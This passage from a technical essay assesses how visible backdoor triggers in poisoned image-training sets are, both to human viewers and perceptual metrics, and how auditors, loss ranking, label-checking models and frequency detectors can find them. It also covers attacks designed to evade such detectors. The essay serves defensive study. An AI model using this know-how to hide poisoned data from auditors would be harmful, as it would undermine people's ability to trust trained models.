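A change to a picture's meaning can also be rated as small. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a picture, and its SSIM with the unswapped version was 0.95. Adding uniform noise to the unswapped version gave 0.87, so by this measure the noise was the larger change. Someone who knows the actors would notice the swap immediately, while someone who doesn't might accept the picture as an ordinary portrait.

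### Equal distances, different pictures

By 2018, researchers knew that a shifted or rotated picture can look the same as the original without being close to it in Lp distance. Sharif and colleagues tested whether two images that are close in Lp distance always look alike. They asked 399 people, recruited through the online study service Prolific, to choose which of ten labels described each small picture. Each person saw one of three sets: unaltered pictures, pictures altered to mislead only a model, or pictures altered by a similar distance to mislead people as well.

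| Distance from the original | Unaltered: correct labels | Altered to mislead a model | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited the images by hand until they looked like other digits. The edits changed only about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, since a short stroke can close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8. For the photographs, software kept the distance fixed while raising SSIM in one set and lowering it in the other. People labeled the set with higher SSIM far more accurately, so SSIM carries some information that L2 and L-infinity lack.

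These experiments show that an Lp distance can fail to reflect even a change that alters what people think they are looking at. They are less informative about subtle triggers because they allowed large changes. An L2 distance of 6 on such a picture is a PSNR of 19.3 dB, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 levels, three times the usual 8. People can also notice grain in a photograph long before they mistake a dog for a cat, which is one reason Sen and colleagues asked about the first noticeable change instead.

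People seem to agree fairly well about which pictures look alike, so a formula might predict their judgement better than L1 does. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, had people pick the altered pictures that looked closest to an original. Different people made similar choices, but the choices could differ from the ranking by L1.

### Do deep features match human judgement?

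Sen and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no pixel norm, SSIM or deep-feature distance fitted their data. A year later, Laidlaw and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.94 between people's judgements and LPIPS with AlexNet. They used the same/different task from the original LPIPS paper and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet pictures. People called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they called a pair different when one picture had been altered, at three strengths of each attack.

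| Evasion attack | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an L-infinity limit (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Noise with an L2 limit | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (the same limits) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

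Both studies used deep features, but LPIPS compares responses position by position at several layers, whereas Sen and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer of a network called Inception V3. They had also designed their evasion noise to change Inception V3's output, so it naturally produces a large distance in the layer just before that output. On the macaw, the just-noticeable noise had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered dots. An attack on a different network might not have produced such a gap, so their result is weak evidence against LPIPS.

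The statistical questions also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged the LPIPS distances and the answers for each attack at each strength, then correlated the 21 pairs of averages. Raising an attack's strength increases both its distance and its visibility, so any sensible measure should show a fairly high correlation. Averaging also removes the differences between individual pictures. Sen and colleagues tested the much stricter requirement that pictures at the edge of visibility all have the same distance.

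LPIPS might well fail that stricter test. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks, PPGD and LPA, and gave them the same LPIPS limits. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. At a limit of 1, they called 25% and 45% different. PPGD may not have used its full allowance, which could explain some of the gap. The often-cited threshold of 0.5 is on the same scale as these limits, but even on that scale it doesn't separate invisible changes from visible ones. At 0.25, people already called LPA pairs different more often than identical pairs, and at 1 they still missed the change in most LPA pairs.

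Laidlaw and colleagues tested no patches, which may matter most for backdoors. They regarded patches as a separate kind of attack because people may be able to see them. All the changes they tested spread over much of the picture, while six of the ten kinds of change that Sen and colleagues tested affected 288 values or fewer. Leaving out small, conspicuous changes makes it easier for a measure that averages over positions to perform well.

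The two conclusions are compatible because LPIPS can rank widespread changes well on average without having a fixed value at which changes become visible. Sen and colleagues published their participants' responses, so other researchers can compute LPIPS for the just-noticeable pictures and see how much it varies between a patch, scattered dots and noise.

### Estimating a threshold

Letting viewers adjust the strength themselves, as Sen and colleagues did, gives a threshold directly, but the result depends on how sure each viewer wants to be before stopping. The alternative is to fix several strengths in advance, show each one many times in random order and record how often people notice it. The percentages usually follow an S-shaped curve:

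P(a) = g + (1 − g) × Φ(log(a / m) / s)

Here a is the strength of the change, P(a) is the share of "different" answers, and g is the share of "different" answers for identical pairs. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the proportion below it, and s sets how gradually P(a) rises. The threshold m is the strength at which people notice half of the changes, after allowing for false alarms.

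The figures from Laidlaw and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the threshold m. Recolouring at the middle strength gave 42% "different" answers. Correcting for false alarms gives (0.42 − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041), or about 40%. The same correction gives 74% at the strongest setting. The limits at these two strengths were 0.06 and 0.12 on the attack's own scale, and interpolating along the curve puts m at about 0.074. For noise with an L-infinity limit, even the 8-level setting reaches only 36%, so the threshold is above 8 levels, outside the range they tested.

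Noise of 8 levels may still be visible. Another common convention sets the threshold where the sensitivity d′ reaches 1, which by the same formula happens here at slightly under 6 levels. Visibility rises gradually, so researchers have to choose which point on the curve counts as the threshold. A security claim may need a much lower point than 50%, because if people notice even a few of an attacker's hundred altered images, that could expose the attack.

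Viewing conditions also affect how often people notice a change of a given size. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues could switch back and forth between the versions, and half had noticed the noise on the macaw by the time the typical change was 2 levels. When people saw each picture for one second with a blank in between, they called only 11% of pairs different at a limit of 4 levels. The pictures and the noise differed too, but switching directly between two versions may make the changed pixels flicker. An owner who has the originals can easily compare them with the altered versions this way.

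No backdoor study appears to have estimated a just-noticeable difference. Liu and colleagues tested most triggers at only one strength, and Lin and colleagues varied the PSNR of their triggers over five levels but didn't show them to viewers. The event-camera study came closest, with results for a trigger at two strengths. Two strengths are too few to estimate both m and s reliably, especially when nearly everyone notices the trigger at one strength and almost nobody notices it at the other.

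Such a curve would be straightforward to measure for existing triggers that use faint noise, blended pictures or warps. It would show, without relying on PSNR or LPIPS, whether the backdoor still works at strengths that people rarely notice. Patches would need at least two curves, one for contrast and one for size. The method is much less useful for triggers such as glasses or a dog's harness, which viewers can see but may not find suspicious.

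### Newer measures and deliberate errors

Measures based on deep features have improved since LPIPS, but not always in ways that help with triggers. DreamSim, a measure from 2023, was fitted to people's choices among generated images that vary in properties such as pose, layout and content, so it is better suited to judging whether two pictures are alike as a whole. Faint grain changes neither the pose nor the layout, so a low DreamSim distance might be weak evidence that people can't see the grain. DreamSim could be more useful when the trigger is an added object that changes the scene. There is little evidence from backdoor research for either possibility, and even Tajalli and colleagues (2026) didn't include DreamSim among their ten image measures.

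A measure that fits ordinary distortions better can still be misled by images designed to fool it, as Ghazanfari and colleagues showed for LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) uses the same human-judged triplets. Software adds a small change to one of the two distorted versions until the measure reverses its ranking. In one example, the change has a root-mean-square size of 3.53 levels (a PSNR of 37.2 dB), and the researchers describe it as hardly visible.

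These experiments don't establish how often a measure gives a visible trigger a low distance, which is the error that would help an attacker. To find out, researchers could take triggers that software has optimised for a low LPIPS and show them to viewers alongside ordinary blur, noise and compression with the same LPIPS. If people noticed the triggers more often, the difference in detection rates would show how much the optimisation had weakened a low LPIPS as evidence that a change is hard to see.

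## What would the auditor of a whole training set notice?

In the viewer tests described so far, usually half the pictures had been altered, though in the test by Xiang and colleagues it was one in five. An auditor doesn't know whether an attacker has touched the training set at all. If one has, the poisoned images may be one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and at those rates an auditor who spots triggers as well as the viewers did would get different results.

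### One pass through 50,000 images

Suppose a training set has 50,000 pictures, as CIFAR-10's does, and 500 of them (1%) are poisoned. The students in the largest user study took about 3.3 seconds per picture when they had similar clean images for reference. At that speed, checking every picture once would take about 46 hours without breaks, which is more than a working week.

Those students flagged 12.46% of the clean images, the figure rounded earlier to 12.5%. If the auditor does the same, about 6,170 of the 49,500 clean pictures will be flagged, whatever the trigger. The number of poisoned images among the flags depends on the attack:

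| Trigger | Detection rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 17.8% | 89 | 6,170 | 1.4% |
| Average of all attacks | 62.2% | 311 | 6,170 | 4.8% |
| Patches | 89.0% | 445 | 6,170 | 6.7% |

The last column follows from the share of poisoned images π, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f:

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

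Flagging pictures at random would be right 1% of the time, so for *WaNet* the 46 hours of work hardly improve on chance. If half the pictures were altered, the same students' flags would be right 59% of the time for *WaNet* and 83% for the average attack. Their flags are less reliable here, even though they see just as well, because there are 99 clean pictures for every poisoned one and each clean picture could cause a false alarm.

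The auditor could flag fewer images. But at these students' average d′ of about 1.5, an auditor who wanted half of the flags to be right would catch only about 9 of the 500 poisoned images. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on the tails of the bell curves, where signal detection theory is least certain.

The number of false alarms also depends on the pictures. At the rate that Liu and colleagues found for ImageNet (under 5.5%), the auditor would flag at most 2,700 clean pictures, and at the rate they found for MNIST-M (30.3%), about 15,000. The students answered only 20 questions each, so nobody knows how well they would have done in the fortieth hour, after thousands of ordinary pictures. Checking the whole set at a more careful pace of one minute per picture would take 833 hours.

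### A spot check of 300 images

Fortunately, the auditor doesn't need to find every poisoned image. One confirmed case is reason enough to distrust the whole collection, so a random sample might do. The chance that n randomly chosen pictures include at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 pictures has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned picture when 1% of the collection is poisoned, but only a 26% chance when 0.1% is. The sample takes about 17 minutes to view.

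A sample that contains a poisoned image is of little use if the auditor looks at the image and moves on. The chance of flagging at least one is 1 − (1 − πd)ⁿ, which assumes that the auditor is equally likely to catch each image with the trigger:

| Share poisoned | At least one in the sample | At least one flagged, average attack | At least one flagged, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 41% |
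| 0.1% | 26% | 17% | 5% |

The auditor would need to sample about 1,680 pictures, instead of 300, to have a 95% chance of flagging a *WaNet* image when 1% of the training set is poisoned.

An auditor who flags a poisoned picture hasn't necessarily recognized the trigger, because they will also have flagged about 37 clean pictures in the sample and can't tell which flags are right. Counting the flags doesn't help either, because a clean collection would produce about 37 on average and one poisoned by the average attack about 39, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 6 in either direction. An auditor who judges pictures one at a time by how odd they look can therefore see the trigger and still be unable to show that the dataset is poisoned. They need other evidence to confirm a suspicion, and a training set contains kinds of evidence that a pair of pictures doesn't.

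### Wrong labels collect in one folder

Suppose a dirty-label attacker takes the 500 pictures evenly from the nine other classes and relabels them "bird". They make up 1% of the collection but 9% of the bird folder, which now holds 5,500 pictures. An auditor can look at 100 pictures from each folder, 1,000 in all, in under an hour. About nine of the 100 "birds" will be cats, trucks, ships or other non-birds, however faint the trigger is.

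People in the viewer tests judged pictures, not labels, so the tests provide no detection rate for this check. The rate is probably high for telling cats from birds, and lower for two breeds of dog or two speed-limit signs in a blurred photograph. The collection would also contain about 1,650 pictures mislabeled by accident, at the 3.3% error rate that Liu and colleagues cite. These would normally be spread over all ten folders, about 165 in each, while the attacker's 500 all have the same label. The auditor should therefore compare folders instead of reacting to single errors.

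At 0.1% poisoning, this cue is much weaker. The bird folder would contain about 5,050 pictures, 50 of them the attacker's, and an ordinary difference in how carefully people labeled birds and frogs could hide those 50.

### Sorting the pictures by loss

Software can choose which pictures the auditor sees first. Abbasi and colleagues' survey of attacks and defences describes a sequence in which fast automatic filters remove the obvious cases, a second kind of score ranks the remaining pictures for human inspection, and comparing each suspect with its nearest neighbours in the model's features helps to confirm or reject it. For example, a picture labelled "bird" deserves a closer look if the ten pictures most similar to it are all labelled "ship".

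Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried a very simple version of such a ranking. They trained a classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean, then used it to score all 50,000 pictures of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 were poisoned in the style of *BadNets*, with wrong labels. The score was the classifier's loss on each picture,

loss = −log p(label)

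where p(label) is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in the dataset. If it gives a picture of a cat a 2% chance of being a bird, the label "bird" has a loss of 3.9 (using natural logarithms). For a clear picture of a bird with a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.1. Sorting by loss therefore moves likely labeling errors to the top.

About 20 of the 300 pictures with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of 300. Sorting by loss would therefore show an auditor about thirty times as many poisoned pictures in the same 17 minutes. Several of the poisoned pictures that Turner and colleagues inspected were clearly mislabeled.

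However, the other 280 or so pictures were clean, and 80 of the 100 poisoned images were further down the list. A classifier trained on 1,024 pictures makes many mistakes of its own, and each one can push an ordinary picture to the top. Turner and colleagues' appendix shows the 20 highest-loss pictures from a version with 75 poisoned images, and most are natural. The researchers who examined the pictures had also planted the poisoned ones. The experiment shows that sorting brings suspicious pictures to an auditor's attention, but it doesn't measure how many an independent auditor would recognise.

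Turner and colleagues ran this test to explain why an attacker would want to avoid wrong labels. They repeated the sorting with 300 images from their own label-consistent attack, and none of the 20 poisoned images with the highest loss was clearly mislabeled. A filter can still rank these images near the top because the attack makes them hard to classify, but an auditor who checks only whether the label fits will pass them.

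A picture can have a plausible label and still be visibly altered. Turner and colleagues altered pictures before adding the trigger, limiting the change to an L2 distance of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale. On a 32×32 colour picture, this is a typical change of 5.4 levels and a PSNR of 33.5 dB, not much fainter than the noise that most viewers in the largest user study noticed beside the original. They checked their pictures for consistency with the label but didn't test whether other people could see the change.

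### Asking another model whether the label fits

A classifier trained on a thousand pictures is unreliable for checking labels. Since about 2023, researchers have also checked labels with models trained on huge numbers of pictures paired with text, which need no training on the suspect dataset.

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a questionnaire to check each picture against its label. A language model first writes questions based on the label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying. A second model, which accepts both pictures and text, answers the questions from the picture and also describes it in general terms. The picture's score is the share of answers that agree with the label, and the software flags the picture if its score falls below a threshold.

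The tests covered six triggers, including the warp from *WaNet*, and every poisoned image had a wrong label. The software found 99.9% of the poisoned images in both CIFAR-10 and 100 classes of ImageNet, while flagging 2.75% of the clean images in the first and 1.55% in the second. Viewers caught the warp only 17.8% of the time, but that made no difference to the software, which only had to detect that an image didn't match its label, such as a cat labeled as a bird.

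The attacks in this test poisoned 9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and almost 10% of the ImageNet pictures, a much larger share than in the worked audit. For ImageNet, the researchers moved 50 pictures from each of the other 99 classes into the target class, which grew from 500 pictures to 5,450 while every other class shrank to 450. An auditor could have found this attack by counting the files in each folder. The software's rates should still hold at 1% poisoning because it judges each picture separately.

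The method depends on a mismatch between a picture and its label, which clean-label poisoning removes. One of the six triggers, the wave-like stripes of SIG, comes from a clean-label attack, but Zhu and colleagues gave those pictures wrong labels too. With correct labels, there would have been little reason for the software to flag poisoned pictures more often than clean ones.

To cover that case, *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two losses. The first comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and is high when the label doesn't fit the picture. The second comes from a model trained on the suspect data itself, after five passes through the training set. An unusually low second loss is suspicious, because a trigger that always appears with the same label makes a picture very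 easy to learn. Turner and colleagues had already seen poisoned pictures reach losses as low as those of clean ones, and often lower, during training.

Xu and colleagues flag the pictures that rank highest on the first loss or lowest on the second, then retrain the model to forget what it learned from them. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average attack success rate over eleven attacks fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. For the three clean-label attacks, the rate after retraining was at most 0.1%.

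That is a good result for someone who wants a safe model, but it isn't a detection rate. The software ranks the pictures and flags a set percentage, so it would flag some even in a clean dataset, and an auditor couldn't conclude from the flags that anyone had attacked the data. The defence also cut the attack success rate to 0.7% when it used a version of CLIP that classified only 7.5% of pictures correctly. A model that weak can't have been reliable about individual labels, so a low attack success rate after retraining doesn't show that the software had found most of the poisoned images.

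Two of the eleven attacks change labels and leave every training picture unchanged. On the measures in earlier sections, each picture therefore scores the same as an identical copy, with an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0. An auditor inspecting the training pictures one at a time could detect such an attack only by checking their labels.

Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used software that audits labels. Neither group asked a model whether a picture looked altered, so the software's success is not evidence that a vision-language model can see a faint trigger.

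### The same pattern in many pictures

Most triggers have to recur in the training set, because a model learns the pattern from repeated examples with the same label. A faint square in the corner of one picture could be a flaw in the file, but the same square in nine of 100 pictures from one folder is unlikely to be a coincidence. An auditor who views those 100 pictures as a sheet of thumbnails may notice the square more easily than in a single picture.

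The largest user study gave people little chance to use this cue. Each informed student judged about 18 altered pictures, drawn at random from 23 settings, and so saw any particular trigger less than once on average. The students' detection rates may therefore underestimate how well an auditor would do after seeing one attack many times. No test described so far has compared detection after rare and repeated exposure to the same attack.

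A computer can use repetition much more efficiently by averaging all the pictures in a folder. The varying contents blur together, while anything always in the same place remains. If 500 of 5,500 pictures have a white patch that raises the pixel values by 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, the folder average rises there by 0.8 × 500 / 5,500 = 0.073, or about 18 levels out of 255. Random variation in an average of 5,500 pictures is under one level per pixel, so the patch should stand out. Fixed noise of 8 levels shifts the average by only 0.7 levels, which is too small to distinguish from that variation. A warp is even harder to find this way because its pixel changes depend on the contents of each picture and mostly cancel. Some attacks generate a different pattern for every picture, which also makes them hard to find by averaging.

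### What a frequency transform can expose

Another way to find regular patterns is to rearrange a single picture. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to the finest alternation of neighbouring pixels. For one colour channel of height H and width W, the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

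D(u, v) = cᵤcᵥ Σᵢⱼ x(i, j) cos[(2i + 1)uπ / 2H] cos[(2j + 1)vπ / 2W]

where cᵤ is √(1/H) if u = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise, and cᵥ is the same with W. With these constants, the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. The transform adds no information and leaves the L2 size of a change as it was, but it can gather a change that was spread over the whole picture into a few numbers.

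Suppose a trigger adds a checkerboard to one channel of a 32×32 picture, raising every other pixel by 2 levels and lowering the rest by 2. The PSNR for that channel is 42.1 dB, and many people would overlook the change. In the transform, however, about two-thirds of the checkerboard's squared size falls on the single coefficient with the highest frequency in both directions, which changes by about 52. That coefficient is usually small in a natural photograph because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The average strength of a frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so a frequency ten times as high is about a hundredth as strong.

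In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) compared the average frequency spectra of clean pictures with those of pictures carrying a range of published triggers. Pictures with any of the triggers had more high-frequency content than clean pictures, though for different reasons. A patch has sharp edges, blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, and image generators leave fine, regular traces when they enlarge their internal grids.

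They then trained a detector on the frequency transforms of clean pictures and of pictures they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blending. The training data included none of the actual triggers. Half of the test pictures carried a trigger, and the detector caught 98.5% of those on average over three datasets. A detector trained in the same way on pixels did far worse. For one of the noise triggers on CIFAR-10, it missed every picture, while the frequency detector caught them all.

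Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and detection rates. Because half of each test set was clean, the false alarm rate is 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy, which is about 2.3% for CIFAR-10 and 12% for the German traffic signs. They also tested a detector trained on CIFAR-10 on traffic signs, and they stress that detection remains high on new datasets. The detector found 96% to 100% of the triggered images, but by the same calculation it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Adjusting it with 100 clean signs and altered copies of them reduced false alarms to about 17%, but its detection rate for the blended picture dropped to 46%.

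Zhu and colleagues later tested the frequency detector against their own method, and it did much worse than in the original test. On CIFAR-10, it found 74% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 18% of the clean ones. It found 40% of the images poisoned with *WaNet*. On ImageNet, it caught TrojanNN 95% of the time and the other five triggers less than 4% of the time. The two teams may have trained the detector differently. Zhu and colleagues gave it clean data equal to 4% of the dataset, whereas Zeng and colleagues had used a full clean training set. An auditor who suspects the only data they have is closer to the situation Zhu and colleagues tested.

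#### Triggers that leave less in the spectrum

Zeng and colleagues also made a smooth trigger without the high-frequency traces, and their detector failed to recognise it. After they retrained the detector on pictures with this trigger, it classified 82.5% of such pictures correctly and caught 89% of those with other smoothed patterns it hadn't seen. Retraining on simpler smoothed patterns had not helped in the same way.

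Later attackers also tried to hide their triggers in the spectrum. Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, argue that the smooth trigger is hidden in the spectrum but visible to the eye, while other triggers are hidden from the eye but visible in the spectrum. They present an attack meant to avoid both problems. Liu, Qiao and colleagues, in *LADDER*, report that their attack changes both the pixels and the spectrum less than earlier attacks did. A normal spectrum was already weak evidence that a picture is clean, and these attacks make it weaker.

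An auditor can also compare simpler statistics. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Flashy Backdoor*, found that their triggers for event cameras scored as highly stealthy on MSE, SSIM and PSNR. They propose counting the active pixels in each recording and measuring how much the values vary from frame to frame. Neither measure requires the original recording, so an auditor can compare each recording with the rest of the collection.

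### What the software leaves for a person to check

Few auditors would throw out a picture just because a program flagged it, so the number of flagged pictures matters. The next table applies the published CIFAR-10 rates to the audit with 500 poisoned images. Confusion training, which Zhu and colleagues also tested, scrambles the normal link between pictures and labels during training, so the model can learn little except the trigger.

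| Method | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are right | Time to view the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, tested by Zeng and colleagues | 490 | 1,130 | 30% | 1.5 hours |
| Frequency detector, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 371 | 9,080 | 4% | 8.7 hours |
| Questions about the label | 500 | 1,360 | 27% | 1.7 hours |
| Confusion training | 490 | 240 | 67% | 40 minutes |

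Confusion training looks best, but it learns from the suspect dataset and might do worse with 500 poisoned images than with the 4,500 in the published test. It also found none of the *WaNet* images on ImageNet, so an auditor who relied on it alone could miss an entire attack.

The method in the second row is hardly better than a person working alone. The other three would save most of the 46 hours and leave a list on which at least a quarter of the pictures are poisoned. The auditor can then sort that list by label. With the questions about labels, the 1,360 false alarms would average 136 per class, whereas the attacker's class would have about 636 flags. Some classes naturally attract more false alarms than others, but a folder with several times as many flags as the rest would stand out, and its wrong labels would be easy to see. With only 50 poisoned images, the attacker's class would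 have about 187 flags against 137 elsewhere, which could easily be an ordinary difference between classes.

If the labels are right, the auditor has to rely on the pixels or on how the model learns. If the trigger is a real pair of glasses worn in a correctly labeled photograph, there is even less evidence, because no digital edit disturbs the image's frequency spectrum. The auditor could notice only that surprisingly many people in one folder are wearing the same pair.
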